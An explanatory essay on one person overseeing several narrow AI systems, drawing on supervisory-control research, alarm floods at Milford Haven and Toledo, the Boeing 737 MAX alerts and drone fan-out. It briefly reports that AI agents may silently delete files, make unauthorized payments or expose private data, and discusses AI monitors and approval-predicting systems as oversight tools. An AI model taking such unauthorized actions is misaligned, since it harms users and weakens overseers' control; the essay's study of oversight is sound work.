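# Human oversight of many narrow AI systems: cognitive load and fragmented accountability

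## What changes when one person oversees several AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system, corrects it when it goes wrong and answers for the result. Increasingly, one person does this for several systems at once. In a hypothetical warehouse, the night supervisor oversees four AI systems. One steers the driverless carts, another monitors camera feeds for people walking in the cart aisles, and a third checks the charging racks for overheating batteries. The fourth is a general-purpose language model that her employer uses to rebook late deliveries. On most nights all four work well.

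The overseer is the person others expect to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to intervene. In control rooms and drone units, her job title is usually operator. She has to both understand all four systems and keep her authority over them at the same time. She may have a stop button for every system and still not know that one needs stopping. Or she may see trouble coming but need a manager's password to change a cart's speed limit.

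### Narrow by design and narrow by assignment

A narrow AI system does one limited kind of job. The battery detector can do only one job because its makers trained it on heat images for that purpose. The delivery model could also draft contracts or write code, but the employer has assigned it a single queue of late parcels. We call both systems narrow here because each gives the supervisor one more thing to follow.

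The battery detector and the delivery model fail differently, though. The detector can miss a hot battery or report a cool one, and a supervisor can learn both patterns. The delivery model is an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task with little instruction along the way. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." Conventional automation follows a policy that a developer fixed in advance, while an agent works out its course of action as it runs, limited only by its permissions, interfaces and computing budget. An agent can therefore make serious mistakes even when its task is small. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that agents may silently delete files, make unauthorized payments or expose private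 data. An agent with access to customer records could publish somebody's home address while rebooking a parcel.

### Supervisory control

Long before language models existed, engineers called the warehouse supervisor's kind of work "supervisory control". The term means setting goals for automated systems, monitoring them and stepping in when needed, instead of controlling them by hand. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles, with particular attention to partly autonomous ones under human supervisory control.

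Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a stricter definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. The computer closes the control loop itself, measuring, acting and measuring again through its own sensors and effectors without waiting for a person. The human sets the starting conditions, watches, receives information and makes occasional adjustments. The workshop concluded that this arrangement relieves people of manual work but still depends on their decisions and is vulnerable to their errors in making them.

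Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that runs to the mid-1980s, traces a development from hands-on control, through computers that process information and then carry out tasks at a distance, to one person supervising several processes, each with its own computer. Sheridan lists the human's jobs, done with a computer's help, as planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring its execution, detecting and diagnosing failures, taking over when necessary and learning from the experience. These jobs come more or less in sequence when there is one process, but they overlap when there are four. For example, the supervisor might be diagnosing a stalled cart while three other systems still need monitoring, and the cart system is not designed to account for that. Foster, writing from computer science, similarly says that agents make allocating attention, rather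 than giving commands, central to oversight.

### The job that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the work that automation leaves to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, drew on process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that a more advanced control system may make the human contribution more crucial. Designers often see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate and for which they may have provided little support.

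Those leftover tasks include taking over in an emergency, and the first difficulty is that manual skill decays without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may make the process swing around its target, and then cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload.

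People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy figures without taking them in. Also, if the employer installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The overseer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that.

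Bainbridge's remedies take time. They include a period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where a more efficient method exists. Someone who oversees four systems needs that practice on each one. She may need the most practice on the systems that rarely need her to intervene, since Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might require the greatest investment in training.

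Not everyone in the field sees the human as the weak part. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which builds on Bainbridge, objects to treating variation in human performance as a liability that training, procedures, design and automation should remove or control. It argues that few of those remedies would work at all if people couldn't vary what they do. Bainbridge would probably not have disagreed. In 1983, Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The dispute is over what to do about lapses and does not change the limits on attention.

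Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and domain skill that oversight requires, and that current products make this worse. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence about AI is early, consisting of self-reports by developers and studies of people who use AI to write or code. Nobody has yet followed a group of agent overseers for ten years. The main support for the claim is older evidence from industrial plants and cockpits.

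### How attention runs out

Cognitive load, or workload, is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued from the 1980s onward that people have several separate pools of this capacity. According to his multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere more when they use the same sense (sight or hearing), the same kind of content (spatial or verbal) or the same stage of processing (taking in and thinking, or responding). A supervisor can listen to a spoken warning while watching a camera feed more easily than she can watch two feeds.

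Designers can apply this by moving one system's messages from the screen to a speaker, but the benefit is limited. Two written explanations from two agents compete for the same verbal resources. Even when one alert is heard and the other is seen, the supervisor has to think about both, and perception and thinking share a processing stage in Wickens's scheme.

The supervisor needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1995 model became the standard one, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. Suppose a cart stops. The supervisor perceives this if she sees its icon turn gray. She understands it if she knows that the cart stopped because the camera system lost its view of aisle six. She foresees what comes next if she realizes that the carts behind it will soon block the charging racks, where the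 battery detector has just reported a warm cell. Each system's display may be accurate, but none shows the danger, which comes from the combination of these events. The supervisor has to connect them herself, a task that hardly exists when there is only one system.

An operator's mental picture of a process also takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that it holds the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made about the process and will use later, rather than raw readings. Operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act sooner has only minimal information to work with.

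People are slower and make more errors just after switching tasks, even when the tasks are simple. In experiments that Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published in 1995, people alternated between judging letters and judging digits, and time to prepare reduced these effects without removing them. The delays were fractions of a second. An overseer loses more time recalling what the agent was doing, what she had already checked and what she meant to look at next. Bainbridge cites a related finding that operators need time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves, and advises that nobody should have to page through displays to learn of trouble in another part of the plant. A person overseeing four AI products from four companies, each with its own window, is in nearly the situation that this advice was meant to prevent.

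### Why a system that usually works gets less checking

Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately before Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They analyzed the mental processes involved and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both.

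The findings on complacency also apply to overseeing several systems, because complacency appears when people have several jobs at once and the work they do by hand draws their attention away from the automated system. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh shows the mechanism. In a simplified flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and occasionally failed to deal with a fault. Participants whose automation had constant reliability missed many more of these failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. People caught nearly all of the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so the participants who missed them had been able to see them but had put their attention elsewhere.

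The psychologist Neville Moray argued that this was not necessarily a mistake. A person with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely fail, and a missed failure does not by itself prove that someone looked too seldom. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and find that the person looked less often. The objection is a good one and matters for blame, but it offers little comfort about safety, because even an overseer who divides her attention perfectly will miss failures if she doesn't have enough attention for all the systems.

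Some older evidence suggests the opposite. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators left most of the assignment work to the computer when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In the 1993 experiment, the load came from other tasks. Both results can be true if the load in Sinaiko's case came from the work that operators shared with the computer. An overseer of several systems is closer to the 1993 case. She may have almost no manual work until she has to intervene in one system. That work then competes with her monitoring, and she checks the other systems least while she is doing it.

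Errors may also be rare among the decisions one person oversees. If each of the four systems makes 100 decisions in an eight-hour shift and gets one in 500 wrong, the shift's 400 decisions will contain 0.8 errors on average.

| | One system | Four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per shift | 100 | 400 |
| Time to check each decision | 4.8 minutes | 72 seconds |
| The same, if each check costs 20 seconds of finding one's place | not applicable | 52 seconds |
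| Expected errors in five shifts | 1 | 4 |
| Expected errors in five shifts from any one system | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the supervisor faces four times as many errors, but her experience of each system is as reassuring as before. Each system she adds competes with the others for her attention, and she sees no reason to check any of them more.

In practice, overseers check a sample of decisions or wait for the system to ask for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users faced with constant requests approve them so that the agent can continue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Checking can also create more work than it saves. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. One person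 can supervise only so many systems effectively at the same time, and robotics researchers call that limit fan-out.

### Causing, preventing, explaining and paying

Asking who was responsible for an error that got through involves at least four questions, though people tend to treat them as one. With several systems, those questions no longer all have the same answer.

In the warehouse example, one company might have supplied the camera system and another the carts. A worker kneels in an aisle to pick up a dropped box. The camera system detects a person, but with a rating of only 55 percent. The carts slow down only for ratings of 60 percent or more, their supplier's default, so a cart keeps its speed and breaks the worker's ankle. A notice about the uncertain detection had been on the supervisor's screen for 40 seconds, but she was reading a rebooking that the delivery agent had submitted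 for her approval.

Both tools contributed to the error, though each did what its supplier said it would do. The fault lies in the connection between them, which neither supplier built and perhaps nobody tested. If every system can pass signals to every other, four systems have six such connections and eight have 28.

The supervisor had the authority to stop the carts, but for those 40 seconds she did not know she needed to use it. Her employer also had the authority to prevent the incident, either by lowering the threshold or by putting a second person on the shift.

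*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Under the employer's procedures, the supervisor is in charge at night, so she will have to explain the accident even though she didn't choose the tools or the threshold.

Liability is the part of accountability that the law enforces. Depending on the country and the contracts, the injured worker might have a claim against the employer, one of the suppliers, or several of them together. Scholars disagree over how to divide this responsibility.

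With a single tool and supplier, these questions at least lead to the same few people. Each added system brings another company and other default settings, while the overseer stays the same. Drawing on work by Enstrom and Rouse, Bainbridge argued that the human must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as a human team that hasn't settled who does what. Mitchell and colleagues find that oversight of AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, whom developers urge to review and double-check without giving them the means to do it well.

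### The case for many narrow systems

There is still a serious safety argument for having many narrow systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI could reach very high capability through a wide range of task-focused services, and that a single general agent pursuing goals across every field would add little of value. Developers could test each component separately, limit the information and computing power it receives, and have independently built systems criticize one another's proposals. Drexler also warned that the services could empower bad actors, make the dangerous kind of general agent easier to build, or develop unplanned agent-like behavior when coupled together. The report distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding it and from monitoring it, and argues that guidance and monitoring need not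 slow basic AI research. However, many applications that act directly on the world call for extensive human involvement. To save attention in those applications, Drexler suggests that systems should predict what people would approve of and ask for advice when they expect concern and are unsure of approval, while other AI systems watch for trouble. This would spare the overseer many routine checks, but it would also give her two more things to oversee, the model that decides when to ask her and the monitor that decides what to report. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system is not working applies to both.

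## Alarm floods in a refinery and a cockpit

Process plants handed most of their monitoring to automatic alarms long ago, and their accident records show what happens when one person has to respond to many alarms. Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. These alarms are much simpler than the AI systems in the warehouse, since most compare one measurement with one limit. But each does a single job independently of the others, and the operator has to work out what they mean together.

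### The refinery at Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and interrupted its power supply. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into gasoline and other light products. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from that unit and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

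Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traced the explosion to a valve. The power dips had disturbed the flow through a chain of vessels, and control valves had closed. When the flow returned, the outlet valve on one column, the debutanizer, stayed shut. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control system indicated that it was open.

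The plant kept pumping liquid into the column and heating it. The liquid could leave only through relief valves that led to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off vented gas. A drum on the flare line catches liquid before it reaches the flame. The refinery had earlier modified the drum's emptying system without assessing the consequences, and the system could no longer keep up. The drum overfilled, liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke.

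The staff had spent those five hours under what HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls "a barrage of alarms". In about the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

None of those alarms could point directly to the stuck valve, because the control system registered it as open. The operators could have found it by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out, but the control room graphics gave no overview of the process. HSE also criticized the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

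The alarm flood and the hidden valve fault were therefore separate problems. Cutting 275 alarms to 20 would have given the operators time to think, but it would not have revealed the valve fault. For the hidden fault, HSE's investigators recommended overview displays that included, where appropriate, a balance of material going in and out. For the flood, they recommended having no more alarms than an operator could monitor and making the safety-critical ones, including those for flare systems, easy to distinguish.

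### How alarms became cheap

In a guide to alarm management, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) describes the wall panels that operators used until the 1970s. The panels showed everything at once, so operators could recognize a disturbance from its pattern. Adding an alarm took panel space and engineering time, and somebody had to justify it. On a computer workstation, operators see only part of the process at a time, and an engineer can add an alarm with a click.

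*Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, describes how engineers add alarms as they find more ways for a plant to fail, until the number of alarms itself becomes a cause of failures.

Suppose a plant has 2,000 alarms and each sounds once every two weeks. No single alarm would be called a nuisance, but together they sound 143 times a day, or about once every ten minutes. That is roughly the limit for one operator in normal running under current standards. Faults also cluster because the vessels and pumps share pipes and power, so a single power dip can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes.

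### How many alarms one operator can handle

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The current edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes Milford Haven among its accident summaries. In the United States, the International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted the standard for use worldwide, and ISA has since begun a third revision.

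The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists the two documents' limits side by side. The limits apply to one operator's console, except for the priority split, which describes a whole system.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes, plant stable | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
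| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about 24 hours | under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | a large departure from this |

The first limit is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process respond before being ready for another. A flood begins at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. At Milford Haven, each of the two operators would have had 125 alarms per ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for a flood.

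These numbers are benchmarks for large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. An employer can't use them to work out how many messages from AI agents a person can handle, since reading one agent's explanation might take longer than dealing with a simple level alarm. But the employer can use the same method of estimating how long a proper response takes and limiting the number of requests accordingly.

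The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), which draws on EEMUA's guide, calls more than ten alarms a minute during a major upset "definitely excessive" and very likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. It describes two to ten a minute as hard to cope with, and says fewer than one should be manageable unless several of them need complicated responses.

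### Ranking, grouping, suppressing and removing alarms

Engineers set an alarm's priority in advance, based on how bad the consequences would be if the operator did nothing and how much time the operator has to prevent them. An alarm that announces an automatic shutdown should not have high priority even if the event is serious, because the operator no longer has time to prevent it. The Norwegian guidance recommends no more than four priority levels and does not let operators change them.

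Ranking alarms by priority works only if most of them rank low. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, too many alarms with the highest priority mean that either the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody has assigned the priorities wrongly. Engineers have an incentive to rank alarms too high, because they may have to explain an accident if they rank one too low, but nobody investigates them for choosing "high".

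Grouping replaces several alarms with one message that describes the state of a whole piece of equipment, such as "compressor tripped". The Norwegian guidance justifies this by the limits of working memory, since a person can keep one meaningful message in mind more easily than the ten readings it summarizes.

Suppressing an alarm keeps it off the main display while it is active. Suppression by plant state does this when the alarm is meaningless in the plant's current condition. A pump's low-pressure alarm, for example, can be suppressed when the pump is stopped, because low pressure is then normal. During an emergency shutdown, hundreds of pumps and valves may set off alarms for changes the shutdown is supposed to produce, and suppressing these helps the operator see the valve that failed to close. A related method, first-out processing, shows the alarm that triggered a shutdown and suppresses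 those that follow from it. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm by hand, usually for a limited time.

Removing alarms is slower. In a process called rationalization, a team of operators and engineers reviews each alarm and asks what the operator should do about it. If the operator has nothing to do, the alarm becomes a log entry. Teams short of time begin with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. They can test a proposed change by calculating how it would have affected the last month's alarms.

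### Turning 24 alarms into four messages

Suppose a brief power failure hits a small refinery unit, and 24 alarms reach the operator in five minutes. The rules for this example come from the Norwegian guidance.

| What arrives | Alarms | What the rules do | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressor trips on low oil pressure, and nine low readings follow from the trip | 10 | Show the trip, suppress its consequences | 1 |
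| A pump under maintenance reports low flow, pressure, speed and current | 4 | Suppress by plant state | 0 |
| Two sensors report a high level in a column, one of them five times, and a third reports no outflow | 7 | Combine into one message about the column | 1 |
| The flare drum reports a high level | 1 | Always show | 1 |
| A storage tank is slightly too cool | 1 | Show with low priority | 1 |
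| A standby generator reports that it has started | 1 | Log as an event | 0 |

The operator then sees four messages, ranked by severity and by the time left to act:

1. Flare drum level high.
2. Column filling, no outflow. Outlet valve reads open: check valve, cut feed.
3. Compressor tripped, low oil pressure.
4. Storage tank temperature low.

The alarm rate falls to 0.8 a minute from 4.8, which the guidance describes as hard to cope with. The message about the drum comes first because the drum may overflow within minutes. The second message explains why the drum is filling and what to do about it.

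Engineers had to do nearly all of this work beforehand. They had to list the nine readings that follow from a compressor trip, connect the maintenance record to the alarm system and, hardest of all, think of comparing the column's outflow with the position of its valve. Without that comparison, the operator would still get a short list, but it would lack the most useful message, which the Milford Haven operators also lacked.

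### One faulty sensor in the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers have long ranked cockpit warnings, and airline pilots train for emergencies. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft still crashed after a single sensor on each fed false data to several warnings and an automatic function at once. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157.

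The sensor measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software, not AI. When the angle was high, it moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse its action with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

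The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the flight data in its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. Alerts showed that the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, as did the altitude readings. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push but did not fully reverse the last few.

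Each of these indications followed correctly from its inputs, but they pointed to different checklists. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. The captain cut electric power to the stabilizer, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight.

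After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the power off. Knowing this procedure was not enough for the Ethiopian crew. They discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest that the power was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

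An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to the common cause. Boeing had intended this alert to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. It did not work on either of the two aircraft. As at Milford Haven, the crews received many messages about the consequences of the fault but none that identified its source.

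### What Boeing had tested

Boeing had used a flight simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column grow heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots faced one clear problem, without a shaking column or a disagreement alert.

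Based partly on this analysis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection a system needs. In choosing this class, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, correct it immediately and follow the procedure they had memorized. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

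The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. The crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews faced. The board said it was not analyzing the pilots' actions, and its findings were preliminary. MCAS also depended on only one of the aircraft's two sensors, a problem that a better-organized cockpit would not have fixed. Boeing's redesigned software compares readings from both sensors.

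In 1996 an FAA team warned that secondary alerts in some aircraft made it difficult to identify the primary failure. A joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. After an Air France Airbus crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew to diagnose blocked speed sensors. They recommended considering a dedicated warning. The authorities had closed that recommendation by February 2019, with the response rated only "partially adequate".

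The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers assess every alert that could accompany a failure, on the MAX and on other airliners, to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to require diagnostic tools that show crews which action to take first. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) later had a working group turn these and other bodies' recommendations into proposals on 12 topics, including assumptions about crews and pilots' response times.

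### What the law required and who was held to account

The US rule on cockpit alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, already required alerts to let the crew identify the problem and determine what to do. Alerts also had to be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occurred at once. A separate rule required warning systems to minimize crew errors. But manufacturers lacked clear direction on how to show that pilots could cope with multiple simultaneous alerts.

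The MAX may not have had to meet the whole alerting rule, because it was a new version of an older aircraft. The Seattle Times reported in October 2019 that Boeing had persuaded the FAA to relax parts of the rule, partly by citing the cost.

Congress tightened the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after two years unless they had a crew alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps pilots prioritize their actions. Two MAX versions were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to give the MAX another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

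After the crashes, Boeing's board removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The charge concerned what two Boeing technical pilots had told the agency about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Muilenburg paid $1 million that year to settle claims that he had misled investors. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement but eventually made a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

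These proceedings were about what people at Boeing told the FAA and investors, not about the failure to test pilots against the combined alerts. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, did raise that failure. He said that airliners should be safe to fly for an "appropriately-trained pilot on his or her worst day" (Shepardson, 2019). But on this point Boeing had used assumptions that the FAA permitted, and the FAA had accepted an analysis that followed its own guidance, so each could say the other was responsible.

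### Nobody owned the total

Nearly every alarm in these accidents existed for a good reason. A refinery needs to know about a high level in a vessel, and pilots need to know that their airspeed readings disagree. Boeing's analysis of stabilizer trim did not cover the stall warning or the disagreement alerts, although the same sensor could trigger them all. The pilots were the first people who had to deal with all of them together.

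The refinery standards are meant to assign that responsibility earlier. They require each site to write an alarm philosophy, which sets the rules for all its alarms, and to regularly measure what reaches each operator. EEMUA's guide also provides for an alarm coordinator and a steering committee. In Britain the standards carry some legal weight. David Embrey, a human reliability consultant, explains that HSE expects major-hazard sites to show that they designed their alarm systems properly and keep them under review.

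Published standards are not always applied. In September 2022, 23 years after EEMUA first published its guide, a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of about 51 every ten minutes across the operators' consoles. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, the flood overwhelmed and distracted the operators and caused delays and errors in their response to critical alarms. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists alarm flood among four safety issues.

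The remedy at Toledo was largely administrative. The company that now runs the refinery told the CSB that it had added EEMUA guidance to its alarm philosophy and measures floods daily and monthly. When a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, the event goes on a list, and staff must review it and identify a fix, so they are now responsible, at least on paper, for the total number of alarms.

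Limiting alarms is easier in a refinery than in the warehouse. A refinery usually has one control system and one employer with the authority to delete an alarm. The warehouse supervisor's four AI systems come from separate suppliers. Each supplier can set a sensible alert rate for its own product without knowing about the other three. False alerts in hospitals and simultaneous requests from driverless cars add up in the same way. Only the organization that employs the overseer sees everything that reaches her, so it has to set the limit.

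### Could suppression hide the alarm that matters?

Any suppression rule can be wrong, because engineers write it before they know what the next accident will look like. Suppose an engineer at Milford Haven had written a reasonable-sounding rule that, after a power dip, the alarm system should ignore a high level in the debutanizer for 15 minutes if its outlet valve is open, because the level will fall by itself. On July 24, when that valve stuck, the rule would have hidden one of the few alarms that pointed to the right column.

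The Norwegian guidance anticipates some of this. It advises against filtering, which removes an alarm from every display, and distinguishes it from suppression, which leaves the alarm visible on detailed screens and in the log. A rule must not suppress any alarm if it depends on an untrustworthy signal. Designers can also add an alarm that goes off when an expected one does not, so that operators notice if a valve fails to report closing when it should.

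These safeguards can fail. An operator may never open the detailed screen during an upset. The rule about untrustworthy signals helps only if something shows that the signal is wrong, and at Milford Haven the valve was simply shown as open. The most robust protection is a short list of key alarms that stay permanently on view, each in a fixed place, because it doesn't depend on anyone diagnosing the fault correctly. One of the guidance's examples is a high level in the flare drum, the vessel that overfilled at Milford Haven.

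The objection also assumes that an operator will see any alarm the system displays. At 25 alarms a minute, most get no real attention, and which ones get missed is largely a matter of chance. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental resources and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. Suppressing alarms at least lets people decide in advance, with time to debate, which ones the operator can safely miss.

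The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may require reducing alarms by an order of magnitude, and that organizations struggle to do this without harming operators' situation awareness. At Milford Haven, even a tenfold cut would have left each of the two operators with more than 12 alarms per ten minutes, which still counts as a flood.

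An AI system could in principle go further by learning from past records which alarms belong together and which need attention first, but the same objection would apply more strongly. Under the Norwegian guidance, operators should understand why the system suppresses an alarm, and the criteria for each one should be documented and easy to find. A learned ranking may not have a written rule that would meet this requirement. Serious floods are also rare and varied, so the records contain few examples of the cases that matter most. It would be safer to let such a system group and order alarms but not hide them, and to keep the key alarms outside its control.

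Better alarms also do not make the operator a dependable last defense. HSE's *Control systems* says safety engineers typically assume that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate might fall to one in 100. HSE's Milford Haven investigators recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on a person responding to an alarm.

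## How many drones one operator can supervise

Refinery standards limit how many alarms reach one operator. Robotics researchers have tried to calculate a related limit, the number of machines one operator can supervise. The US armed forces paid for much of this work. At the time, a single military drone needed a team to run it, and planners hoped to have one person supervise several aircraft that mostly flew themselves.

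Early simulations disagreed on how many vehicles one operator can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), cite results from 1 to 12 for aircraft and from 1 to 8 for ground robots. These ranges are too wide for planning shifts. Much of the variation arises because some vehicles need far more attention than others.

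### The fan-out formula

Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline. On average it can fly for 120 seconds before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and the operator then needs 20 seconds to bring it back. The 120 seconds are its neglect time (NT) and the 20 seconds its interaction time (IT). While the drone flies alone, the operator has time for six interactions of 20 seconds each, so she can look after six more drones of the same kind. With the first one, that makes a fan-out (FO) of seven:

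FO = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the formula in the same way, by counting how many interactions fit into one period of neglect. Either of two changes would raise the fan-out to 13: engineers could make the drone able to fly for 240 seconds without help, or interface designers could cut the interaction to 10 seconds.

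Both times also depend on what counts as acceptable performance, which somebody has to decide. If the pipeline company wants the drone to stay within 2 meters of its route instead of 10, the neglect time shrinks and so does the fan-out, even though the drone and the operator are the same.

Seven drones is the most optimistic estimate for one operator. She works without a break through each 140-second cycle, finishing with the seventh drone just as the first needs her again. This requires the drones to be identical, their jobs to be independent, and the operator to always know which drone needs help. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, add that requests would have to arrive one at a time and be answered immediately. They conclude that these conditions cannot hold.

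### How researchers measure the two times

How long a person leaves a robot alone depends partly on trust. To measure this neglect time, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first put simulated robots at random places in a maze, gave them random goals and timed how long they made progress. The results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected a robot early if they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short, easy goals if they did not trust it to get around obstacles.

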